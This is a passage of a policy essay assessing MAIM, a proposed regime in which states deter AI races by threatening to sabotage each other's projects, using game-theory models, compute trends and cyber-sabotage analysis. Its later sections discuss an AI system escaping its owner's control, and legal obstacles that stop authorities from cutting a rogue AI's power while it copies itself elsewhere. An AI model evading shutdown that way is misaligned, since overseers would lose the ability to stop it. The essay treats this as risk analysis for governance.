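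Secrecy would be a more serious problem for MAIM than it was for Israel in 1981. States can use sabotage to restrain one another only if they know roughly where the important projects are and how advanced they are. After a successful attack, the owner has a strong reason to rebuild somewhere harder to find. A large AI data center is more difficult to hide than a laboratory, but the owner might move to smaller sites and accept slower progress, much as Iraq accepted a slower route to the bomb. One attack could therefore remove the vulnerability that later attacks would depend on.

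Fordow is also mixed evidence for burial. It was too deep for Israel's own bombs, but the United States could still hit it with larger ones. Hardening gave Iran time and increased the force its enemies had to use. This fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning that strong protection may leave rivals with only violent options. But Israel also bombed Osirak, which stood in plain view and had little protection, so exposure does not prevent an attack either.

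All these targets belonged to countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys cases in which governments bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and finds that such attacks are relatively rare. Great powers have been especially cautious with one another. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet programme, although some Americans urged a preventive war. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways of stopping China's programme and raised the subject with Moscow, then let China test its first bomb. Soviet officials hinted at an attack on Chinese nuclear sites during a border conflict in 1969 but did not carry one out.

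These decisions are evidence against the prediction that great powers will sabotage a rival rather than live with a dangerous new technology. The evidence is not conclusive, because a rival's first bomb threatened a gradual loss of advantage and left time to build protected forces in response. Supporters of MAIM have to show that a rival's superintelligence would not leave enough time to respond.

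## Would vulnerability deter a race or provoke an attack?

Leaving an AI project open to sabotage gives its owner less reason to race for superintelligence, because the attempt is more likely to fail. It also gives rivals more reason to attack, because an attack is more likely to work. MAIM's supporters expect the deterrent effect to be stronger. Its critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined racer, and some think it could start a war.

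### When is racing worth the risk?

Consider a state that can either make a bid for superintelligence or hold back. Let m be the chance that a rival stops the bid, V what the state would gain by succeeding, and L what sabotage would cost it beyond what it would have given up anyway by holding back. The state races if

(1 − m) × V > m × L.

Suppose V is 100 and m is 0.8. The expected gain is then 20, so L has to exceed 25 for the threat to deter the state. The loss needed for deterrence, L, falls quickly as sabotage becomes more reliable (higher m) and rises in proportion to the prize, V.

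| Chance that a rival stops the bid | L needed if V is 100 | L needed if V is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 25 | 250 |
| 95% | about 5 | about 53 |
| 99% | about 1 | about 10 |

The last column matters because nobody knows what superintelligence would be worth to the state that had it. A forum post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that an enormous or infinite payoff could destabilise deterrence by tempting states to act aggressively. If V were infinite, only certain failure would deter a state.

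Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or a rival destroys it, which amounts to saying that L is close to zero. If so, a state should race whenever it has any chance of completing its programme, just as bank robbery would be hard to deter if a failed robber only went home without the money.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats tied to the riskiest methods would still push a state towards safer ones. Suppose a recursion offers a prize of 100 with an 80 percent chance of sabotage, while a slower route offers 40 with a 10 percent chance. Even if L is zero, the expected gain is 20 from the recursion and 36 from the slower route, so the threat gives the state a reason to switch to the slower route, though not to stop developing AI.

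This is their best answer, and it makes a more modest version of MAIM defensible. But it works only if rivals can tell the two routes apart and leave the slower one alone, and if the slower route doesn't gradually turn into the faster one.

The expense of hardening is also supposed to deter racing, since a racing state would bear it even if nobody attacked. With the original numbers and an L of 10, the expected gain of 20 exceeds the expected loss of 8, so the state races. If hardening adds an expense of 15 without reducing the chance of failure, the total of 23 exceeds the gain, and the state holds back. But if hardening cuts the chance of failure from 80 to 60 percent, the expected gain rises to 40 and the total falls to 21, so the state races. The expense therefore deters only when hardening gives poor protection, as it may in the first year or two of a building programme.

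V also depends on what happens to a state that holds back. If holding back would certainly let a rival win, and the state counts being dominated as a loss of 100, then success is worth 200 more than restraint and L has to exceed 50. If the state is confident that it could sabotage its rival's bid, restraint is much safer and V stays near 100. This favours keeping both sides vulnerable, because each can hold back more safely if it can stop the other.

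Mazarr restates two further objections from the RAND essay, both of which suggest that m is lower than MAIM's supporters assume. The first is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is weaker if the rival needs to stop only the leading project. The second is that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could use it to block the attack. The threat may therefore fail against the project that most needs stopping, which gives the rival a reason to act early.

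### Red lines and warning time

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis judges MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing partly on Mazarr's earlier writing. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers the threatened response. A state must be unable to cause the harm without crossing the line, the other side must be able to see it cross, and both must know where the line is. Abecassis considers the lack of such a line MAIM's main defect.

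Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could react. The same fleet of AIs that writes ordinary software might be able to design a weapon against a nuclear arsenal if given different instructions, so the step from one to the other might be very short. The line is also blurred, because each new model speeds up researchers a little more than the last. A state could approach full automation gradually, without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to object.

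Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, creates other problems. AI models tend to improve at many tasks at once, so a company that wants a better programming assistant will also get a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict how good the next model will be at a given task, and they often find ways to improve a model after training. A foreign government would have to judge what models can do, and what they may soon be able to do, from a distance.

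Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect a recursion to take months or years, argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. They note that no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke an American nuclear response. Delaney adds that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response.

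These examples show that a vague line can deter, but they involve acts that a government knows are hostile when it commits them. A pilot who enters foreign airspace knows the risk, whereas an AI company that improves its software may not realise that a foreign government considers the improvement intolerable, and its own government may not have noticed it. Vague threats would therefore work better against an openly declared national project than against a company's routine progress.

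Abecassis also argues that it is circular to expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and the inspections were supposed to detect them. The state might get around this by threatening something unrelated to AI, but that would amount to blackmail, and its rival would have strong reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and add inspections later. That could work if spies can see enough at the outset to make the first threats believable.

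Even a well-timed attack might only slow a project. Military theorists distinguish denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from punishment, which makes the actor regret it even if it succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is an attempt at denial, and Abecassis doubts it could prevent much. Developers track a training run closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. In the tabletop exercises he describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

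To hold a project back indefinitely, a saboteur must undo work at least as fast as the owner does it, and must keep doing so after the owner has learned from earlier attacks. Slower sabotage only delays the project. Suppose a project needs six more months of work, and the saboteur can attack every three months, destroying two months of work each time. After three months the project has three months of work left, and the first attack raises that to five. The second attack leaves four months of work and the third leaves three, so the project finishes after twelve months instead of six. If each attack destroyed three months of work, the project would never finish.

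If denial is unreliable, the threat has to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That would raise L and so answer Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's objection, but Abecassis warns that deterrence by punishment is less stable and more likely to escalate. A threat limited to AI projects may therefore be too weak to deter, but broadening it enough to deter may make it too dangerous to carry out.

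Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. These are easier for outsiders to monitor and more practical to deny. His version would prevent advanced AI altogether rather than shape how states build it, so both sides would give up benefits that Hendrycks and Khoja hope to keep.

### Models of a two-country race

Game theorists at RAND have tried to work out when restraint is stable. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The countries choose once, at the same time, and exactly one gets AGI. The winner receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning, x, is below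 one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

The outcome depends on whether

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating while the other does not. Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3, so that this gain is 16. The table gives each country's average payoff for a small and a large shared risk.

| Choices | c = 10 | c = 25 |
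|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for the faster, 34 for the slower | 51 for the faster, 19 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

With the smaller risk, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when mutual restraint would have given them 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the larger risk, each country prefers to do what it expects its rival to do. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration can then both persist, and the difficulty is getting both countries to settle on restraint, the better outcome.

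Abraham and colleagues did not include sabotage, but a simple extension shows the effect MAIM's supporters hope for. Suppose the threat of sabotage reduces the average payoff from accelerating by s. With c at 10, an s above 6 makes mutual restraint stable, because a country that accelerated alone would get less than the 60 it gets from mutual restraint. A threat of this size could make cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. If s is above 16, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a strong threat could persuade even a country that distrusts its rival to hold back. The extension assumes that sabotage falls only on countries that accelerate, which requires each side to recognise when the other is accelerating.

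In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. They can then use a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. This sustains restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if, in the meantime, mutual restraint brings greater rewards than mutual acceleration. The arrangement is weaker if the countries believe AGI is close, because they then expect few remaining rounds in which to punish cheating. Abraham and colleagues also stress that punishment works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

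*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include sabotage, and its results are less comforting. In Root's first game, the United States and China's economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. Root then adds new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes accumulating dangers to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

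Under MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to hold sabotage in reserve as a response to dangerous projects, but in Root's basic game both countries use it because each has an incentive to, and both end up worse off. If Root's game is closer to the truth, leaving projects exposed would invite routine sabotage of harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. Repeated play worsens competition in Root's model but can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues. These models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting what two governments will do.

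Fear of catastrophe is one assumption that matters a great deal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. If a first strike succeeds with probability π and failure brings destruction D, then, leaving out the fixed cost of acting, a strike pays only when the prize exceeds

(1 − π) × D ÷ π.

With even odds of success, the risk is worth taking only if the prize is larger than the destruction, and with a one-in-ten chance the prize must be nine times as large. More destructive weapons therefore make both sides more cautious. In that paper's model of the AGI race, the size of the destruction does not affect a state's decision. Waiting does nothing to reduce the danger of a global disaster, because a rival may cause one anyway, so even extreme fear does not persuade a state to slow down.

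In the table above, too, a country whose rival is accelerating gains 16 by accelerating as well, whether the shared risk is 10 or 25. Fear supports restraint only if one side's restraint makes the other's more likely. MAIM might create that link, because a state that could stop its rival would no longer have to assume that disaster was coming whatever it did. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In RAND's first model, that is true if both countries think the shared risk outweighs the advantage of going first and each expects the other to hold back.

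### A promise that may expire

The state making the threat might prefer a deal to an attack, since fighting hurts everyone, but a deal is worth little if the other side will soon be strong enough to ignore it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon set it out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and a later RAND study of preventive war draws on his paper.

Imagine two countries that dispute benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. They are equally strong today, and a war would give the winner everything but cost each side 100. Each expects 500 − 100 = 400 from fighting, while an even split would give each 500. Now suppose one of them will dominate the other after a year. The rising country could hand over all the benefits in the first year, but it would then have no reason to give its weaker neighbour more than, say, 10 a year. The neighbour would receive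 at most 100 + (9 × 10) = 190 from peace, so it fights now for an expected 400. Both would have been better off with the even split. The rising country may even intend to honour it, but it cannot prove today that it will still want to next year.

Superintelligence would be an unusually severe case, because the change in power could be large, quick and permanent. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant and international pressure no longer worked. The United States could build the promise into the AI itself, by specifying that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without this safeguard. Delaney suspects that Washington would not want to restrict itself that much. China would also need to verify that the AI in use was the one with the safeguard.

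*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might show that it would not threaten its rivals' existence even if its AI allowed it to, and suggests that even raising their confidence somewhat might be enough to avert a preventive war. Self-interest could also restrain the United States. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets a state get its way from one that lets it do so while risking or giving up almost nothing. Crushing China might still put some American cities at risk or divert resources from a rapidly growing economy, so a dominant United States might decide against it.

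Mutual vulnerability is another partial solution. While a rival can still sabotage the leader's project, the leader has a reason to keep its word, because breaking it could provoke an attack. That reason disappears once the leader has a superintelligence that can protect itself. A rival that doubts the leader's intentions has to act before then, and the pressure to act grows as the project nears completion. This gives the leader a strong reason to hide how close it is. Vulnerability therefore helps keep the peace in the early stages but makes the final stage more dangerous, unless the two governments find a better guarantee in the meantime.

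### Who would attack whom?

States have gone to war before to stop rivals from gaining a decisive advantage, so there is some reason to expect preventive war over AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework of the variables that affect this risk and applies it to AGI in three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one.

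That second finding reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which a worried follower restrains the leader. A plausible explanation is that a state with AGI would have better weapons and an existing advantage to defend, while a follower would have to attack a stronger opponent because of a forecast. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the second project may be in the most danger, just as it is about to catch up. Leaving that project exposed would help the leader keep its monopoly, which is the outcome MAIM is meant to prevent. The follower could harden its project, but under MAIM the leader would treat that as evidence of hostile intent.

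The United States did not try to preserve its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s by attacking the Soviet programme. But in the Cuban missile crisis, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it was prepared to risk nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union gain an advantage. They find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over AI research that looks harmless, and doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate a rival's programme. They would expect much greater risk-taking if one side could see that the other's leading AIs were going through an intelligence explosion. On this view, the danger of attack is small until near the end of the race.

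*Demonstrating Restraint* notes that writers on the subject differ dramatically about the likelihood of preventive conflict, and puts Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are predicting a somewhat different event from Burdette and Demelash. A covert cyberattack that delays a training run would count as sabotage under MAIM but hardly as a war, so one can consistently think that sabotage is likely and war is not.

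Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which players typically form four teams representing governments and companies in an AI race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers say that this concern has grown over time. In these cases the follower attacks, contrary to Burdette and Demelash's expectation.

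RAND has run hundreds of simulations to prepare officials and company leaders for disruption by advanced AI, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. In its "Day After" exercises, a simulated national security adviser leads participants as they work out what an acute crisis means for American security. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of these games built around a scenario called Two Moonshots.

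Games are weak evidence about what governments would do. The organisers tell players that transformative AI is near, which removes the doubt that might restrain a real leader, and the players don't risk losing a real city. But the followers' attacks in Intelligence Rising fit what the models predict. If leaders believe that the winner takes everything, V is higher for the state that races, and its rival fears greater harm. MAIM depends on governments holding this belief strongly enough to make their threats credible, but the same belief makes leaders more willing to gamble.

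### Is the vulnerability mutual?

Under the ABM Treaty, each superpower had cities to lose, but AI projects are much less evenly matched. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If each country destroyed the other's site, the United States would lose about 14 times as much capacity as China.

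An American threat to answer sabotage in kind would therefore be rather weak. If the United States lost 50 in a Chinese attack and the most valuable Chinese site were worth 7, the attack would still be worthwhile for China even if the United States retaliated against that site. To impose an equal loss, the United States would have to hit many Chinese data centers or something other than AI, and either would be a larger step towards war.

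What a country can lose depends on more than capacity. A country with few advanced chips may be hurt more by losing each one, especially if it cannot easily buy replacements. The gap in chips is also wider than the gap in AI capabilities, which Wildeford and Delaney put at only months. And one pair of data centers is weak evidence of each country's total computing power.

Inequality also affects how much the follower wants to attack. Delaney points out that China has no need to sabotage anyone if it expects to stay close behind by imitation or theft. But running and improving a stolen model takes chips, and a country short of them might fall behind even with the same software. As China's shortage worsens, it will find slowing the leader down more attractive. American restrictions on chip sales, which are meant to preserve a lead, could therefore make the lead less safe.

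Russia is the extreme case because it has a large nuclear arsenal and capable hackers but a weak AI industry. It could threaten an American or Chinese project while having almost nothing comparable to lose. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot compete in AI by other means. Only ordinary military deterrence, which existed long before MAIM, would restrain Russia, since a threat against its own AI projects would not. The vulnerability of AI projects is mutual only between states that both have projects worth sabotaging, and other nuclear powers would have reason to exploit it without being similarly vulnerable themselves.

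### What each side seems to believe

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, considers four interpretations of China's aims and concludes that the truth is probably a messy mixture of them. AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. In Mazarr's similar reading, American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model.

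CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. To gain wealth or military power from AGI, a state would have to apply it to particular tasks and do them more cheaply than by other means. If Chinese leaders share that view, the first premise of MAIM fails and they have little reason to sabotage anything. The report divides the contest into four phases, in which both countries pursue AGI, one is on the brink of it, one alone has it, and finally both have it. It warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives.

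It recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to explore when and how Washington might block a Chinese AGI project. This is advice to rehearse a decision and does not endorse an attack. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China builds AGI first, and putting AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing. It is still notable that a mainstream think tank lists American intervention against a Chinese project among the options officials should study. MAIM's supporters could take this as a sign that governments will come to think as they predict, though China may take it as evidence that the United States means to keep rivals from catching up.

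Among Chinese sources, the *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 comes closest to expressing the fears that MAIM requires. But a government that fears an intelligence explosion it cannot control has good reason to want everyone to slow down, including its own companies. That fear does not imply that the government expects an American monopoly or would attack to prevent one.

Delaney's estimate of about 25 percent combines judgements on these points. Delaney gives 70 percent to the first premise, that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence, assuming that Chinese intelligence will follow American progress closely and that takeoff will be slow enough to notice. But many influential people in China doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence, and nuclear weapons would be hard to neutralise even with superintelligence.

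The 60 percent for the second premise is based on weighing China's attachment to its sovereignty against its fear of escalation. Missile strikes on American soil would be especially risky, since China seems to have no way of showing that a long-range missile strike is not nuclear. Custom also makes such attacks less likely, although they would be less unthinkable if a war over Taiwan were already under way. The last 60 percent, for the United States backing down, is based on the American public's dislike of nuclear war and the chance that China would slow its own programme in return. But Washington might think China was bluffing, or hawks might present any compromise as surrender.

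The same figures also say something about provocation. On Delaney's numbers, the chance that China fears domination and acts on that fear is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In 40 percent of those cases the United States does not back down, which gives

0.42 × 0.4 ≈ 0.17.

So a slowdown after sabotage is about one and a half times as likely as the United States pressing on despite serious attacks. Pressing on would not necessarily lead to war, since the United States might only move the work to better-protected sites, but most routes to war would start with a decision to press on. The three premises also affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, and an American government that expected to give way might not race at all, in which case deterrence would have worked without an attack.

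Readers of Delaney's essay have argued for both higher and lower estimates. One doubts that China's elderly party leaders will ever be confident enough in such an outlandish prospect to risk a war over it, particularly while their own technology executives assure them that China is only slightly behind. Another thinks an ingrained desire for parity would be enough to motivate milder sabotage, and gives the three premises probabilities of 90, 95 and 70 percent, which multiply to about 60 percent. For direct strikes, the same reader lowers the second probability to 20 percent, which would reduce the result to about 13 percent.

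This second reader expects a few years of persistent, low-level cyberattacks, with no event dramatic enough to start a war and no agreement to slow down. Governments would mostly retaliate with more sabotage, because when under pressure to respond, they could step up covert operations without risking open conflict. The players in Abecassis's tabletop exercises behaved in much the same way. Mutual vulnerability would then delay superintelligence on both sides without deterring either from trying to build it.

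## Could the vulnerability last as technology changes?

In the mid-2020s, the most advanced AI projects need so many chips that satellites can photograph the buildings that hold them, and MAIM depends on this. If a team could train a dangerous system in an ordinary office block, its rivals would not know what to watch or what to strike. The reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that this may happen.

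### The same capability from fewer chips

Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from fewer calculations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The slope k measures how much a model gains from a larger run with the same methods, and b measures how good the methods are. From three families of Meta's Llama models they estimated k at 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

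e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a capability that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 17,000 after one year and 2,800 after two, for a training run of the same length. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the power demand would fall from 150 megawatts to about 4 over those two years. A 150-megawatt site would be easy to spot in satellite images, while a 4-megawatt site could share a building with other tenants.

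The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain each year. The highest come from Llama 3.1, whose results Ho and colleagues distrust. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave an older figure of about threefold a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Chips today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold (older estimate) | 100,000 | 33,000 | 11,000 |
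| Sixfold (central estimate) | 100,000 | 17,000 | 2,800 |
| Twentyfold (Llama 3.1 only) | 100,000 | 5,000 | 250 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a much smaller site could achieve the capability in two years. A follower might get there faster by training on the output of a stronger model, which is possible for anyone who can query or steal the leader's system. Ho and colleagues left out models trained this way.

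Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and 8,000 could do it in a year.

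In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The correction is fair, but a red line at 10^26 operations would still have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, makes the same point about regulation, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

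### Why the newest capabilities may still need the largest sites

A fall in the number of chips needed to match a given AI system matters most if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. The reader who defended MAIM thinks a state is threatened by the gap between its AI and its rival's, whatever their absolute level. The leader can use the better algorithms too, and run them on far more chips. If 2,800 chips can match today's frontier in two years, a project with 100,000 should be well beyond it by then, and rivals would still worry about the large project rather than the small one.

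The two fears behind MAIM, domination and loss of control, therefore lead to different forecasts. A project that could bring domination should remain large and visible for as long as extra chips bring a worthwhile advantage. The risk of losing control is less likely to stay confined to large projects, because a system that can escape its owner's control doesn't become safer when a rival builds a better one. Once a few thousand chips are enough to train such a system, watching the largest sites will not prevent it from escaping.

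Ho and colleagues' results support the view that the amount of computing power still matters. They found that leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better algorithms alone would have provided about 0.3 of that. A project that never bought another chip would have improved a little more than half as fast as the leading models.

Some algorithmic advances also help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run but by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A small hidden project that copied the design would gain little from it. How common such advances are matters a great deal here, because the sixfold figure assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate at every size. Ho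 and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this assumption.

Research also takes chips of its own. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose an attack destroys 90 percent of a project's research chips. If human researchers supply all the labour, progress falls to 0.1^0.45, or about 35 percent of its former pace. In an intelligence recursion, the researchers are AIs running on the same chips, so labour and computing power both fall by 90 percent, and progress falls to 10 percent of its former pace. An automated project should therefore be more sensitive to the loss of its data centers than one that relies on human researchers.

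This supports MAIM, but it also changes what rivals should watch. A company that trains each model with modest resources may use many more chips on experiments, which are easier to divide among buildings than a single training run. The company's total number of chips would then be a better guide than the size of its largest site.

Rivals could also watch published test scores for signs of faster progress. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the rate of AI progress. Detection usually took two to three months when every model sped up, which might be soon enough to notice a recursion that takes a year. But the method raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no speedup, and a secret project would not publish test scores.

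### Spread out, buried or in orbit

Chips have to exchange updates constantly during training, so developers place them close together. Developers have been loosening that constraint for several years. Google trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data center in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated fibre network joining AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. These projects still use a few very large buildings, which satellites can find.

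In a more radical method, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites compare results. Google DeepMind's *DiLoCo* (2023) matched ordinary training with eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less. The following year, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model on three continents, with less than a thousandth of 10^26 operations. This showed that widely scattered computers can be used together to train a real model, though the scale was too small to concern any government.

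Spreading a project across many sites would probably make it hard to stop sooner than it would make it hard to detect. If ten equal sites each hold a copy of the model, losing one removes a tenth of the computing power, and the rest can carry on. A rival that had photographed all ten might still hesitate, because disabling most of them would take a much larger attack. Wildeford and Delaney also expect distributed computing to help a state keep its project secret, but that would require sites small enough to pass for something else.

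Efficiency gains could also make it practical to bury data centers. A frontier-scale site is slow and expensive to bury, but a site with a few thousand chips doesn't need an enormous excavation. Some commercial data centers already operate in former mines, including Lefdal in Norway, which cools its equipment with fjord water. A state could not hide next year's frontier project there, but it might hide one that matches the frontier of two years earlier.

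Orbital computing is at a much earlier stage. In November 2025 the company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip, and Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own chips by early 2027. Satellites can get nearly continuous sunlight, which would spare developers the wait for a grid connection. The difficulties include launch costs, radiation, repairs and the need to radiate away all the heat.

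Under MAIM, moving data centers into orbit could make an attack more tempting, as moving them to a desert could, but harder to carry out cleanly. Radars and telescopes can track satellites, nobody lives near them, and an owner can't put them under concrete. A large cluster would need many satellites, though, so a rival would have to disable a lot of them, and shattering them would leave debris that endangered the rival's own spacecraft.

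### AI on both sides of a cyberattack

Supporters of MAIM prefer covert cyberattacks to missiles, so they need such attacks to keep working. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Only selected organisations received it, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but found it unclear how much the model improved at finding flaws in practice.

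The distinction between finding and exploiting flaws matters because attackers have to do both, while defenders only have to find flaws and repair them. Better exploitation gives owners less time to make repairs. Better discovery might help owners more than attackers, since owners can search their own code at leisure without breaking in first. Based on Epoch's evidence, attackers have the early advantage, particularly against owners who are slow to fix known problems.

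The vulnerability may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that a frontier project could use so many AIs to repair its software that even a state's best hackers would struggle to get in. Better surveillance could also expose human saboteurs. They add that states with strong cyber forces have carried out rather few very damaging cyberattacks, even during wars, so AI projects may already be less vulnerable than MAIM's supporters assume. They regard the eventual balance between attack and defence as unknown.

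In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether a state can sabotage the same rival repeatedly. Each attack may use up a method, and each side may close further weaknesses in the meantime. Suppose a state knows 20 secret ways into a rival's project, and the rival's AI closes 30 percent of the remaining ones each month. After six months, about two are left (20 × 0.7^6 ≈ 2.4). To maintain a supply of 20, the state would have to find six new ones every month.

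The project nearest to superintelligence will probably have the best AI for this work, so its exposure to cyberattack could shrink fastest just when its rivals most wanted to exploit it. Some weaknesses would take longer to fix, because an AI can rewrite software quickly but cannot replace a building's cooling equipment or make every employee trustworthy. Barnett and Scher also worry that governments will not develop ways to sabotage AI projects before the projects' owners fix their weaknesses.

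### Cutting the power

A data center's power supply may be less of a weak point than it seems, because backup power on the site can keep it running without the grid. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes two recent events in which this happened. The American government counts on this ability. In July 2026, the Energy Department wanted East Coast data centers off the grid so that residents could run their air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026).

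Backup generators need fuel, so a long enough outage would still stop most sites. But for the first hours or days, an attack on a shared power plant might black out the neighbours while the data center keeps working. That is the opposite of what city avoidance is meant to achieve, and it weakens the case for treating power plants as a milder target than data centers.

Colgan and colleagues, who were not writing about sabotage, asked whether American officials could stop an AI system that had escaped its owner's control. They found that neither federal nor state authorities could quickly and lawfully cut its electricity. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the main obstacle is legal, because the power grid's rules don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site urgently. If the company refused to act, the government would probably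 have to go to court, and the AI might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

This finding creates a problem for MAIM, which works only if a threatened government can back down. Suppose China discovers what looks like an intelligence recursion at an American company and demands that it stop within a week. The president might agree but be unable to shut the project down in time if the company objected. Colgan and colleagues think officials might ignore legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. They are more concerned about intermediate cases, in which the danger is real but disputed. A disagreement over whether a rival's project had crossed a red line would probably be one of these cases.

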